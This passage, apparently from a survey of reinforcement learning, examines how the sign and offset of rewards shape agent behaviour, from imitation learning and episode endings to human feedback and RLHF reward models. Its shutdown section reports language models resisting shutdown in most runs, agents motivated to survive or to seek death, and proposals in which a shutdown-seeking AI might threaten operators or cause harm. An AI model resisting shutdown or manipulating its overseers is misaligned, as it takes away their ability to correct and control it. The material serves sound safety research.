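The agents with positive rewards ran until the time limit in every task. In Empty, a constant negative reward per step solved the task without any demonstrations, because reaching the goal was the only way to end the episode early. In GoToDoor, the agent with the same constant reward went to the nearest of four doors, which was sometimes the right one. The agent with a learned reward for the final state did badly in GoToDoor, which Jena and colleagues attribute to all endings sharing that state. If much of the return comes from being in it, opening the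 wrong door earns nearly as much as opening the right one. However, they tested their own on-policy version of the method, while the original is off-policy.

Wang and Li (2021), in *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning*, found nearly the opposite on six simulated robot-control tasks. These are their results for GAIL with PPO and five demonstrations, on a scale where a score of about 1 matches the expert.

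| Reward | Ant | BipedalWalker | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Reacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 1.10 | 0.97 | 1.01 | 1.07 | 1.10 | 0.91 |
| Negative | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.10 | 0.89 |
| Neutral | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.11 | 0.91 |

Wang and Li suggest that survival bias may be less widespread than people had thought. Their choice of tasks explains much of the result. In the first four of their six tasks, an episode ends early when the robot falls, so a bonus for surviving encourages the right behavior. HalfCheetah and Reacher always run for a fixed number of steps, and the three formulas do about equally well on them, as the derivation predicts. None of the six tasks resembles a maze in which the agent should finish quickly, so they were unlikely to reveal survival bias.

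The neutral formula's failure is more informative. The formula gives zero reward at D = 0.5, but an untrained agent's steps look nothing like the expert's, so D starts out much lower and nearly every reward is negative. Kostrikov and colleagues had warned that with this formula, agents often learn early in training to end their episodes instead of imitating the expert. Results also depended on the algorithm, since on BipedalWalker the neutral formula did poorly with PPO and very well with TD3, while the negative formula failed with both.

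Wang and Li also tried rewards of D and e^D. Both are positive and rise with D, but D lies between 0 and 1, while e^D is never below 1. D did as well as the positive logarithm on every task. With e^D, the agent scored 0.56 on Hopper, 0.24 on Walker2d and 0 on Ant. Wang and Li suspect that giving a reward of at least 1 even for steps that look nothing like the expert's harms learning early in training.

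### Centring rewards when episodes end

In a task that ends, reward centring acts as an offset of −R̄, where R̄ is the estimated average reward. In a maze where every step gives a reward of −1, the average reward is also −1, so centring turns every reward into 0, and the rewards no longer favour finding the exit.

De Asis, Elsayed and He (2026), in *Extending Differential Temporal Difference Methods for Episodic Problems*, make centring safe with the final-step adjustment described above. They subtract R̄ from the reward on every step except the last, where they subtract R̄/(1 − γ). In the maze with γ = 0.9, R̄ is −1, so every step earns 0 except the last, which earns −1 + 10 = 9. A route of n steps is now worth 9 × 0.9^(n−1). This is exactly 10 more than under the original rewards for every n, so the agent again prefers the shortest way out.

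Dividing by 1 − γ is impossible without discounting, so De Asis and colleagues give a second form. It stores a common level m for the values instead of the rewards, and subtracts (1 − γ) × m on ordinary steps and m on the last one. With γ = 1, this leaves the ordinary rewards unchanged and subtracts m once from every episode that ends. m behaves like one extra parameter shared by all the value estimates. De Asis and colleagues used this to prove that the estimates converge for a fixed policy when the value function is linear, with or without discounting.

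On a ten-by-ten grid where every step gave a reward of −1, centred Q-learning completed significantly more episodes than ordinary Q-learning. When the only reward was 1 at the goal, the two performed about the same. This was expected, because the values are much further from zero when every step is penalised, and centring removes most of the distance the estimates would otherwise have to move.

De Asis and colleagues also tried centring with neural networks that learn from each step once and then discard it. Centring improved results in four of five small arcade games and made no difference in the fifth. In simulated robot control, it helped considerably in Ant and HalfCheetah and did no harm in three other tasks. They tuned how fast the common level adapts separately for each task. A speed of zero gives the original algorithm, so with enough tuning the method should rarely do worse.

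### Endings that are not part of the task

All these repairs require choosing a value for the end of an episode, and the right value depends on why the episode ends. The rules of chess end a game at checkmate, but a robot experiment may stop because a motor is overheating or because the researcher wants to try again. In the robot's case, the rewards stop only because the experiment was stopped.

In *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State for Temporal-difference Learning with Mis-designed Reward*, Kobayashi (2023) argues that assuming a value of 0 after such an ending makes the ending look worse than carrying on if rewards are usually positive, and better if they are usually negative. He tested this on a simulated double pendulum that the agent must keep upright on a cart. The episode ends when the pendulum falls. The original rewards are positive, and he made them negative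 by subtracting 10 from each. The table gives the average scores, apparently in the original rewards, for agents based on PPO and SAC.

| Value after the end | PPO, positive | PPO, negative | SAC, positive | SAC, negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 5,501 | 36 | 8,662 | 36 |
| Estimated as if the episode had gone on | 1,031 | 61 | 9,357 | 6,443 |
| Same estimate, lowered | 8,003 | 6,020 | 9,358 | 8,132 |

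By the derivation above, the offset changes the optimal policy. Kobayashi remarks that it should not, and describes the 36s as a failure to learn the optimal policy. An agent that balances well earns about 9.4 per step, which becomes −0.6 after subtracting 10, and these negative rewards accumulate for as long as it balances. An agent that falls after four or five steps receives no more of them. If the fall really is the end, falling quickly is the best policy for the new rewards, and both algorithms found it.

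Kobayashi's own method, in the last row of the table, estimates the value of the next state as though the episode had continued, then subtracts a correction. The correction is never negative, and it shrinks when the robot appears, from the value estimates, to have settled into a steady state. This makes ending an episode look worse than continuing it, whatever the sign of the rewards. Unlike the closing reward, the method does not preserve the ranking of policies. It assumes that endings are usually bad, so it is better suited to robots that may fall over than to robots that should finish a job.

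He also tried it on a real robot, a chain of five motorised joints hanging from a bar, which had to swing as widely as possible. The rewards were always negative, and the episode ended if a motor drew too much current. When the value after the end was set to zero, the robot learned to overload its motors as fast as possible. When the agent estimated the value as if the episode had gone on, it kept failing, because the rewards did not depend on current. He ran each method three times, and only the lowered estimate produced the swinging motion.

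Time limits cause a related problem. In the simulated arm task Reacher, every episode lasts equally long, so an offset cannot change the best policy. But when Kobayashi treated running out of time as an ending with a value of zero, the SAC agent scored −15.2 with all-positive rewards and −6.3 with all-negative ones. When he estimated the value as if the episode had continued, the scores were −6.1 and −7.3, respectively. He no longer treated the time limit as an ending for the real robot.

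## Reward sign and an agent's attitude to shutdown

Kobayashi's robot learned to stop its negative rewards by overloading its motors. An agent that can bring about its own shutdown faces a similar choice. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) proved that an ideal agent avoids certain death if its rewards are never negative, and seeks it if they are all negative.

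### An agent that can die

Their ideal agent is AIXI, a mathematical model of a perfect learner that Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could generate, gives simpler ones more weight, adjusts the weights as it gains experience, and picks the action with the highest expected discounted reward. No computer could run it, but researchers can prove theorems about it. AIμ is a version that knows from the start how likely each possible response from its environment is, so it has nothing to learn.

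After each action, the agent receives an observation and a reward. The probabilities of all possible observation-reward pairs normally add up to 1, but in AIXI's model of the world they can add up to less. This is because some of the programs AIXI considers stop producing output and run forever, and no algorithm can identify all of them, so AIXI cannot exclude them.

Martin and colleagues interpret the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies. If the only two possible responses have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, the agent has a 10% chance of receiving nothing. It chooses each action in reply to the latest response, so if none arrives, it never acts again.

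### Why death is worth zero

To calculate the value of a policy, the agent multiplies each possible future reward by its probability and its discount, then adds up the results. Once the agent is dead, there are no rewards to add. Martin and colleagues construct a second environment, in which the missing probability goes to a death state that gives a reward of 0 forever. Theorem 5 of their paper implies that each policy has the same value in both environments, because the probabilities now add up to 1 but every new term in the sum is 0. The agent therefore acts as if death were worth 0, even if nobody specified that value and the agent has no concept of death.

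The two main results have short proofs, which assume that at least one available action has a nonzero value. If rewards are never negative (Theorem 7), that action's value must be positive, so AIμ does not take an action that is certain to kill it. If rewards are always negative (Theorem 8), every action that might leave the agent alive has a negative value, so AIμ takes an action that is certain to kill it if one is available.

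Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9 and an agent can work for a reward of 0.7 per step, idle for a reward of 0.2 per step, or die at once. Subtracting 1 from every reward moves the range from [0, 1] to [−1, 0].

| Choice | Original rewards | Offset of −0.5 | Offset of −1 | Offset of −1, also applied to death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 7 | 2 | −3 | −3 |
| Idle | 2 | −3 | −8 | −8 |
| Die | 0 | 0 | 0 | −10 |

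Death is the worst option under the original rewards but the best with an offset of −1. Working is always worth 5 more than idling. Death's rank changes because, as in the episodic tasks above, the agent stops collecting the offset when it reaches the end.

Both theorems concern certain, immediate death, but an agent with positive rewards may still risk death. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, give an example with a safe action that earns 1 and a risky one that earns 2 but carries a 50% chance each time that the agent dies before the reward arrives. They weight the first reward by 1/2, the second by 1/4 and so on, so always playing safe is worth 1 and always taking the risk is worth 2/3.

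Subtracting 0.6 from both rewards leaves them positive, at 0.4 and 1.4, but taking the risk is now worth more than playing safe (0.47 versus 0.4). The risky action still earns 1 more than the safe one, while the agent would lose smaller future rewards by dying.

### Setting the value of death

A designer can replace the hidden zero with an explicit number by adding a death state and choosing its reward. In the last column of the table, the offset applies to that state too. All three values are 10 lower than under the original rewards, and the agent again prefers to work. Its preference now depends on whether being alive gives more reward than being dead, not on the sign of the rewards. An agent whose rewards were all positive would still seek death if death gave a reward of 1 forever and everything else gave less.

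Wyeth and Hutter question whether the missing probability represents death. They know of no strong argument that the two tend to coincide. The gap could mean that some of the agent's hypotheses have stopped making predictions, so the agent doesn't know what comes next. A cautious agent could fill the gap with the lowest possible rewards. In the example with rewards of 1 and 2, it would then expect at least 1 per step whatever happened, so the risky policy would be worth 4/3 and would beat the safe one. Under this rule, adding a constant to every reward changes both values equally and cannot reverse the choice. When the lowest possible reward is 0, as in the usual range of [0, 1], the rule gives the same values as treating the gap as death. Wyeth and Hutter add that ignorance does not by itself justify such pessimism.

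Giving shutdown an explicit value does not make an agent willing to shut down. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) discusses work by Turner and colleagues, who model shutdown as a state that leads only to itself. An agent that enters this state can do nothing else, so shutting down is the best choice only under a very particular reward function. Adding the same constant to the reward for every state, including shutdown, would not change that.

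No offset reliably makes an agent indifferent to shutdown. In the table, an offset of −0.7 would make working worth exactly as much as dying, but the agent would avoid death if the reward for working were slightly higher and seek it if the reward were slightly lower. Thornley (2024) proved more generally, in *The shutdown problem*, that under conditions that look harmless, agents will often try to prevent or cause their shutdown button being pressed, even when they must give up something they value to do so.

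AIXI also has to use experience to estimate its risk of dying, but it only ever experiences survival. Suppose an agent initially gives equal weight to two worlds that are identical except that one is safe and the other has a 10% chance of killing it at each step. After it survives 20 steps, its belief in the dangerous world has fallen to 11%, whichever world it is in. Martin and colleagues proved that AIXI's estimated chance of death on the path it follows shrinks to zero in the long run, however dangerous that path is. AIXI can still believe that an action it has never tried, such as jumping off a cliff, would kill it.

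### Negative rewards as a tripwire

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, described how positive rewards could produce a strong drive to survive. They considered an agent with rewards between 0 and 1 that learns to control its own inputs and gives itself a reward of 1 at every step. It can then increase its total reward only by surviving longer. They argued that, in a simplified case where the only danger is replacement by a program that always receives 0, the agent's best policy is the same as that of an agent whose only aim is to survive. With rewards between −1 and 0, the most the agent could give itself would be 0, the same as its replacement receives, so this reason to survive would disappear.

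Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a safety device. As long as the agent can't end its life, its task is continuing, and subtracting a constant from every reward to make them negative doesn't change which work is best. If the agent becomes capable enough to destroy itself, it does so instead of improving itself further. Unlike other proposed tripwires, this one doesn't need a designer to specify a forbidden condition, which an intelligent agent might find a way around. The designer would still have to give the agent a safe way to destroy itself, which the paper calls a significant challenge.

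*Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) developed the idea into a fuller proposal for an AI whose only final goal is to be shut down. Its designers would put obstacles in the way of that goal. If they were worried about hacking, for example, they could lock the shutdown button in a safe with a cryptographic code and offer to open it in return for useful work. The AI would do the work if it couldn't break the code, and otherwise it would open the safe and shut itself down.

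They argue that shutdown is easier to define than human flourishing, for instance as computer use below some threshold. An AI with the goal of shutting down also can't be excessively cautious after it succeeds, because it can no longer do anything. An AI with the goal of making a thousand paperclips might keep using resources to check that it had made them.

Goldstein and Robinson suggest training an AI to seek shutdown by giving it a large reward for pressing a shutdown button. But the AI may come to value the button press itself, which would give it a reason to disable the button's effect and keep pressing. They mention the negative rewards of Martin and colleagues as a possible solution, since an agent that receives only negative rewards gains nothing by staying on to collect more.

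*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a similar problem. If an agent also receives reward for steps towards shutdown, it may stay on and repeat those steps indefinitely. This is a positive circuit like the one that kept Randløv and Alstrøm's cyclist riding in circles.

### Harm as a route to shutdown

People usually switch off a machine that misbehaves, so an agent that prefers to be switched off has an incentive to misbehave. Soares and colleagues raised a version of this objection in 2015, warning that such agents would manipulate people into shutting them down. Critics of the newer proposal add that serious harm may work better than minor harm, because people respond to it faster.

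Suppose an agent receives a reward of −1 at each step, and rewards are not discounted. If it does its assigned work, its operators shut it down after 50 steps, so its return is −50. If it threatens them, they shut it down after 5 steps, so its return is −5.

Goldstein and Robinson's remedy is to shut down misbehaving agents slowly. The operators cut the agent's computing power until it can barely act, but delay the final shutdown. If the delay lasts 100 steps, threatening the operators earns the agent −105, and it does better by working. Goldstein and Robinson also argue that a failed attempt would end with the agent switched off, so its designers could correct the environment and try again.

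The arithmetic works only if the operators still control the agent and can make it harmless before they switch it off. An agent that could force an immediate shutdown would have no reason to fear a slow one. Trying again also works only if the first attempt did no irreparable damage. Goldstein and Robinson mention an AI that destroys itself with a bomb and kills many people, and another that regards its copies as part of itself and tries to destroy the world to make sure none survives. They also consider an AI that disempowers humanity so that nobody can interfere with its shutdown, but they think a simple attempt at shutdown would be more reliable, because people might stop an AI that tried to seize power.

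Even without these dangers, rewards of mixed sign would make the tripwire unreliable. With an offset of −0.5 in the table, the agent ranks death above idling but below working. Whether it shuts itself down then depends on how well it expects to do, and an agent that had become very capable might expect to do well. A designer who wants the guarantee of Theorem 8 has to keep every reward below zero, including those for successful work.

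One advantage of mixed rewards is that a request to shut down can persuade an agent to do so. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out that such a request is evidence that carrying on could be catastrophic. Suppose it convinces the working agent in the table, with its original rewards, that carrying on has a 10% chance of a catastrophe worth −100. Carrying on is then worth 0.9 × 7 − 0.1 × 100, or −3.7, so the agent prefers to shut down. If no reward could be negative, no warning could make carrying on worth less than 0. Thorstad's argument also requires the agent to care about the outcomes that worry the people making the request.

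### Evidence from trained systems

AIμ maximises expected reward by definition, but a system trained with rewards might not pursue reward at all, so the theorems don't directly predict what a trained system will do when someone tries to switch it off. Training can still produce the behaviour they describe, as it did in Kobayashi's pendulum task, although his results show only that the agents learned a way to end episodes.

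Hou, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *ProRL*, observed the opposite in a recommender system that builds a list of up to ten items, such as films, to lead a user gradually towards a target item. The system could stop at any point, but each additional item earned a positive reward on average. Within a few hundred updates, it was producing nearly identical lists of the maximum length for every user. In a simplified mathematical model, Hou and colleagues proved that training drives the probability of stopping towards zero whenever the expected reward for each further step stays above some positive minimum. Subtracting the average step reward removed the incentive to make lists longer and improved the final results. Again, this is evidence about when an agent finishes a task and doesn't show whether it would accept shutdown.

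Tests of shutdown in language models have changed the instructions instead of the rewards, so they don't show whether the sign of the training rewards made a difference. In a study that Thorstad summarises, Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. Three models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs. Telling the models to comply cut this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind tested three models and found that resistance disappeared when the researchers explained how to comply.

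No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to change the sign of the rewards and measure how a trained agent responds to shutdown. The closest is in *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026), where agents collect coins in small grids and can press a button that delays shutdown. With ordinary rewards, which are positive for coins and 0 for everything else, the agents almost always chose the same episode length in a given grid.

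To train agents with no preference about when shutdown comes, Cullen and colleagues changed the rewards in two ways. They divided each coin's value by the most an agent could collect in an episode of the chosen length, so that choosing a longer episode gave no extra reward. They also reduced the reward for choosing the same length repeatedly. With two possible lengths, repeating the first choice on the second run multiplied the reward by about 0.95, and switching multiplied it by about 1.05. Agents trained this way scored about 0.75 on a measure of how evenly they varied their episode length, compared with 0 for ordinary agents.

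*Towards Shutdownable Agents* reports newer results for language models that could give something up to influence when shutdown happened. The training cut the average probability of doing so from 0.62 to 0.30 in a Qwen model and from 0.42 to 0.23 in a Llama model. Thorstad objects that an agent trained to be indifferent to episode length will sometimes choose a short episode even when a longer one would let it achieve far more.

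Researchers could use the same grids to test the effect of reward sign. In one grid, shutdown comes after two steps, and the agent can collect a coin worth 2. Pressing the button adds a third step and lets the agent reach a coin worth 4 instead. Without discounting, an agent that maximises reward should press the button unless the penalty for each step is more than 2. Cullen and colleagues did not test step penalties.

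## Where zero lies when rewards come from people

In most of the tasks so far, a designer wrote the rewards in advance. If a person gives them instead, by pressing a key or moving a slider while the agent acts, the zero point depends on how readily that person praises and scolds, and most people praise more than they scold.

Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, asked 18 people to teach a simulated robot to bake a cake. The robot learned by Q-learning, and its trainers could send it any number between −1 and 1 at any moment. On average, 69.8% of a trainer's signals were positive. Most trainers already favoured praise in the first quarter of the session, well before the robot was behaving correctly, so its progress doesn't explain the bias. Some trainers said they believed the robot would learn better from positive feedback. Thomaz and colleagues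 also suspected that people gave up on punishment because it seemed to have no effect. A Q-learning agent rarely reacts visibly to a single signal.

Knox and Stone found an even more lopsided pattern in the records of 46 people who had trained agents to play Tetris or to drive a simulated car up a hill. In total, 45 of them gave more positive reward than negative, and one gave equal amounts. Even the eight Tetris trainers whose agents could not clear ten lines in a game gave more positive reward than negative.

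### Praise that keeps the agent from finishing

Generous praise easily creates positive circuits, the loops described earlier whose total reward is above zero. With γ = 0.99, a loop that earns an average of 0.5 per step is worth about 50. If each key press gives a reward of +1, the trainer would have to press the key about 50 times at the goal to make finishing as attractive as staying in the loop.

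Knox and Stone, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2012), tested how often this happens. Their first task was mountain car, in which a car must rock back and forth between two hills to reach the top of one. They fitted a model to each of 19 trainers' records to predict the reward that trainer would give for any action in any state. They then trained new agents on these predictions, with 15 discount factors from 0 to 1. Each agent had 4,000 attempts of at most 400 steps.

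With γ = 1, all 19 trainer models led to the worst possible performance, with the car never reaching the top in the last 500 attempts. The same was true for 18 of the 19 with γ = 0.99. Yet for every trainer, the agent collected more predicted human reward per attempt with γ = 1 than with γ = 0. Knox and Stone watched five of the failing agents, and all five were going round in circuits. The agents typically drove well at first, then abruptly got worse as they learned where they could collect praise.

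The original trainers had taught agents that maximized only the next reward, and they might have taught differently if the agents had also counted later rewards. So Knox and Stone had 42 people train agents live, in a 30-cell grid where the shortest route to the goal took 19 moves. Each agent used one of five discount factors, and success fell steadily as the discount factor rose.

The trainers tried to adapt. With γ = 0 they all gave mostly praise, while with γ = 0.99 or 1 most of them gave mostly punishment. One trainer, working with γ = 0.9, complained that the robot hardly responded to the reward key and that only the punishment key worked. But 35 of the 42 trainers created at least one positive circuit, including half of those who had given mostly punishment. The other seven had all given less than 0.63 units of praise for each unit of punishment.

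### Short-sighted agents and tasks without an end

An agent with γ = 0 can't learn to exploit a positive circuit, because it ignores everything after the next reward. In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) point out that earlier projects with human trainers had already moved toward lower values, often 0.7 or 0.75, whereas researchers rarely set γ below 0.9 when a programmer wrote the rewards. Knox and Stone's framework, TAMER, uses γ = 0 and picks the action with the highest predicted reward. But the agent learns only what its trainer approves of in each place, not the purpose of the task, so the trainer has to approve every step of the route.

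The other remedy keeps the agent far-sighted but makes the task continue after the agent reaches the goal. The agent returns to the start, so reaching the goal no longer stops it from earning more praise. This has the same effect as giving it a final reward worth as much as starting again. With 107 new trainers on the same grid, agents did about equally well at every discount factor below 1, and generous trainers were no longer less successful than strict ones.

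Far-sighted agents had also learned something about where the goal was. Knox and Stone started the 19 successfully trained agents with γ = 0.99 from each of ten cells off the best route, and all but one agent reached the goal every time. When an obstacle blocked the usual route, 9 of the 19 found a way around it, compared with one of 14 agents with γ = 0.9 and none with a lower γ.

A simpler repair would be to shift the trainer's signals until they are all negative. Knox and Stone rejected this because it assumes that every ending is a success. When they added a pit that was closer to the start than the goal was, an agent with only negative rewards would have done best by falling into the pit repeatedly.

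Removing the ending worked well in the grid partly because the agent could recalculate the value of all 30 cells about 40 times per step. This isn't feasible in larger tasks, so Knox and Stone tried an agent that planned only along paths leading from its current position. It took 272 steps on average to first reach the goal, compared with 93 for the agent that updated every cell. Since its estimates started at 0 and most rewards were positive, it stayed near familiar cells, like a Q-learning agent with a positive offset. This was especially harmful here because a trainer can't reward the moves near the goal until the agent gets there.

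For this agent, removing the ending gave no clear advantage in the grid. In mountain car, where the agent's updates were also concentrated near its current state, removing the ending improved results at every discount factor γ from 0.3 up, but performance still fell as γ rose above 0.7. Knox and Stone suggest starting the reward predictions at a rough guess of the average reward. Starting them much higher would make the agent explore for so long, and so often against the trainer's feedback, that it would seem unable to learn. They tested neither idea, and they recommend short-sighted agents for practical use.

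In the version with the pit, when episodes could end, the agent with weaker planning reached the goal more reliably than the agent with better planning. Knox and Stone attribute this to the weaker planner being worse at finding the positive circuits.

### Praise as a message

People may not mean praise as something for the agent to collect, which is how all these remedies treat it. Thomaz and colleagues had noticed that 15 of their 18 trainers sent rewards about an empty bowl or tray that was still on the shelf. The robot had done nothing with the object yet, so these trainers were apparently telling it what to pick up next.

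In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) designed a task to separate the two readings. A virtual dog has to walk along a path to a house without stepping into the garden. If the dog treats feedback as a reward to maximise, the teacher must make sure that the dog can't collect a net positive reward by walking in a loop. Loops don't matter if the dog treats feedback as a comment meaning "right" or "wrong", because it then has no reason to add the comments up.

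The yard was a three-by-three grid, and the correct route took four steps. In the first experiment, 39 people watched 24 different dogs take one step each and responded on a scale from −1, a mild electric shock, to +1, a few treats. Ho and colleagues added up the responses along a six-step loop that goes up the path, turns off before the house, crosses the garden and returns to the start. Four of these steps are correct and two are wrong, so a teacher who gave +1 for each correct step and −1 for each wrong one would give +2 per lap. The participants' responses totaled +1.20 per lap on average, and the total was positive for 36 of the 39. A dog with γ = 0.99 that ran this loop forever would collect about 20, whereas walking to the house could earn it at most 4.

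A second experiment followed a single dog over eight days. Its scripted behaviour improved until it was perfect on days six and seven, and on day eight the dog ran the loop. By then the 37 participants had cut back their praise for correct steps, but 24 of them still gave the loop a positive total, and the average total across all 37 was +0.67.

A fuller analysis in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) suggests that excess praise is not the whole problem. Responses in the first experiment averaged −0.03, so people had used reward and punishment about equally, and subtracting the average reward would have changed almost nothing. With γ = 0.99, the feedback from 38 of the 39 participants would still have led a reward-maximising dog to go round a loop. Such loops can arise at any average reward because they depend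 on how the praise for going forwards compares with the punishment for going back.

Subtracting 0.2 from every response would have cancelled the six-step loop for the average participant. But 16 of the 39 rewarded almost any step onto the path, even one in the wrong direction, so a dog could earn praise just by walking back and forth. An offset large enough to stop that would also have turned much of the praise for correct steps into punishment.

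Ho and colleagues repeated the experiment with 80 people, half of whom could give only physical responses and half only verbal ones. In the physical group, 36 of the 40 participants created positive circuits that, by their own account, a dog would find worthwhile, as did 35 of the 40 in the verbal group. This is evidence against the objection that people treat a scolding as a message but not a shock.

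In *Social is special*, Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017) report that people kept rewarding the intermediate steps even when the dog was a learning program that turned back to collect the reward again. They argue that learners also benefit from treating feedback as information. A child who shares toys only for her father's praise has no reason to share when he is away, but one who takes the praise as evidence that sharing is worthwhile may carry on. People seem to expect punishment to work in a similar way. In *Punishment*, Sarin, Ho and colleagues found that people expected a punishment to be as effective when it only sent a message as when it left the recipient worse off.

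### Feedback that depends on the learner

Even if feedback is a comment, it needs a standard for what counts as good. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) showed that this standard depends on how the learner has been behaving. Participants trained a virtual dog to reach a goal without crossing some green cells. In the first two episodes, the dog walked through the green cells (bad), took a detour (alright) or took the best route (good). In the third episode, every dog took the same detour. The table gives participants' responses to the first step of that episode, on a scale from −50 to 50.

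| Dog's earlier behaviour | Average response | Median response |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People praised an agent's step if they had seen it do worse before, and punished the same step if they had not. MacGlashan and colleagues conclude that human feedback resembles an advantage, which is how much better or worse an action is than the current policy's average, so the trainer has in effect already subtracted that average as a baseline.

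Their algorithm, COACH, therefore puts the person's feedback f directly into the policy-gradient update, where the return minus the baseline would normally go:

change in parameters = α × f × ∇ ln π(a|s)

The agent never adds up future feedback, so it has no reason to run in loops. The algorithm also handles trainers who praise less as the agent improves. Once a policy always takes the best action, that action's advantage is zero, and the trainer can stop responding without undoing what the agent has learned.

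People's feedback matches an advantage only approximately. If the match were exact, the detour would have scored about zero after alright behaviour and lowest after good behaviour. Its average score was instead lowest after alright behaviour, although that difference was not statistically significant. In the eight-day experiment with the dog, people also kept praising steps that the dog had already mastered.

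COACH tolerates some error of this kind. MacGlashan and colleagues showed that the algorithm converges to a local optimum as long as the average feedback for an action equals the action's value minus an amount that doesn't depend on the action. So if a trainer is too generous by the same amount every time, the average update is still correct. But the feedback for poor actions may then be positive, in which case the agent again makes the committal updates described earlier and risks settling on a poor action.

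The researchers tested COACH on a small wheeled robot with a camera, teaching it five behaviours such as following a ball. Each took less than two minutes to train. TAMER learned only the three simplest and tended to forget them. In one test, the trainer taught the TAMER robot to stay still near the ball by giving many rewards in quick succession, and later rewarded it once more for staying. The robot then drove forward, because TAMER had treated the single reward as a new, lower estimate of what staying was worth. In COACH, any positive signal strengthens the action, because zero separates encouragement from discouragement. The trainer was one of the researchers, so these tests don't show how well COACH works with people unfamiliar with the concept of advantage.

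### Scores learned from comparisons

Researchers can ask people which of two things is better instead of how good each one is, so that the choice doesn't depend on where anyone puts zero. This is the usual approach in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to train language models. Annotators see two answers to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. A second network, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score that predicts these choices, and the language model then trains on the scores.

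The standard way to turn scores into predictions is the Bradley–Terry model:

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If A scores 3 and B scores 1, the model predicts that people will choose A over B 88% of the time. Scores of 103 and 101 give the same prediction, and so do −7 and −9. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) note that adding a constant to every score doesn't change the predictions.

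Each prompt can also have its own constant, because annotators compare only answers to the same prompt. Suppose the answers to an easy prompt score 5 and 4, and those to a hard prompt score −6 and −8. Adding 20 to both scores for the hard prompt would fit the comparisons equally well. During training, each comparison pushes the preferred answer's score up and the other's down with equal force, so it doesn't directly move their average. That average depends on how the network started out and on what it carries over from other prompts. A positive score therefore doesn't mean that an answer is good, or even that people would prefer it to no answer.

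### When the missing zero is harmless

For the main purpose of RLHF the constant doesn't matter. The language model has to choose among answers to the prompt in front of it, and they all share that prompt's constant. Developers usually also penalise the model for moving too far from its starting version. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) gives the standard combined reward for an answer y to a prompt x:

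r(x, y) − β × [ln π(y|x) − ln π₀(y|x)]

Here π₀ is the starting model and β sets the strength of the penalty. The policy that maximises the average of this quantity gives each answer a probability proportional to

π₀(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β).

Adding c to every score for the prompt multiplies each of these terms by exp(c/β). Dividing by their sum, so that the probabilities add up to 1, cancels this factor.

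The length of the answer doesn't change this, even though a language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and decides when to stop. According to *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026), the standard recipe uses only the reward model's output at the last token of the answer. The constant is therefore added only once, whether the answer has ten tokens or a thousand. Reward models often favour long answers, but *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes this to annotators, who are more likely to find what they wanted in a longer text. That preference affects the difference between two answers' scores, so changing the constant can't remove it.

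The constant can still slow learning, as an offset does in other tasks with a fixed number of rewards. Here, a learned baseline must estimate a separate constant for each prompt.

### When it changes the task

The constant causes trouble when the agent can collect it more than once. Suppose people compare video clips of a robot, each 25 steps long, and the reward model scores every step. Adding c to each step's score adds 25c to both clips, so the comparisons can't determine c. If the robot then trains in a task that ends when it falls over or reaches a goal, c acts as an ordinary offset, rewarding long episodes if it is positive and short ones if it is negative, even though nobody chose its value.

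Comparing clips of different lengths would have revealed the constant, because it adds 10c to a 10-step clip and 30c to a 30-step clip. If people find the two equally good and c is 0.1, the longer clip scores 2 points too many, and the model wrongly predicts that people will choose it 88% of the time. Training would correct that error. A language model that was scored after each of its messages and could decide when to end the conversation would face the same problem as the robot.

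The constant also matters when one option gets its reward from something other than the reward model. Suppose a developer gives a reward of 0 to any answer that runs past the length limit and uses the reward model to score the rest. If the model scores the better of two complete answers to a prompt −2 and the worse one −4, running past the limit gets a higher reward than either. A reward model that scored them 3 and 1 would make running past the limit the worst choice, yet the annotators' comparisons fit both models equally well. Discarding every answer that scores below zero would be arbitrary for the same reason.

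In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out how much of a reward function different kinds of data can reveal. They assume unlimited data from people who make mistakes at exactly the rate the Bradley–Terry formula predicts from the difference between two returns. If people compare complete runs, from a starting state onwards, the data determine the rewards except for two kinds of change: altering rewards that the agent can never reach, and adding the potential-based shaping described earlier, with the same potential in every starting state. This shaping shifts the return of every run by the same amount, so the best policy stays the same.

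Adding the same constant to every reward is not on that list when episodes vary in length, because it changes the difference in total reward between long and short runs. The theorem covers comparisons between runs from different starting states, so the constant must be the same for all of those states. When people compare only answers to the same prompt, each prompt can have its own constant.

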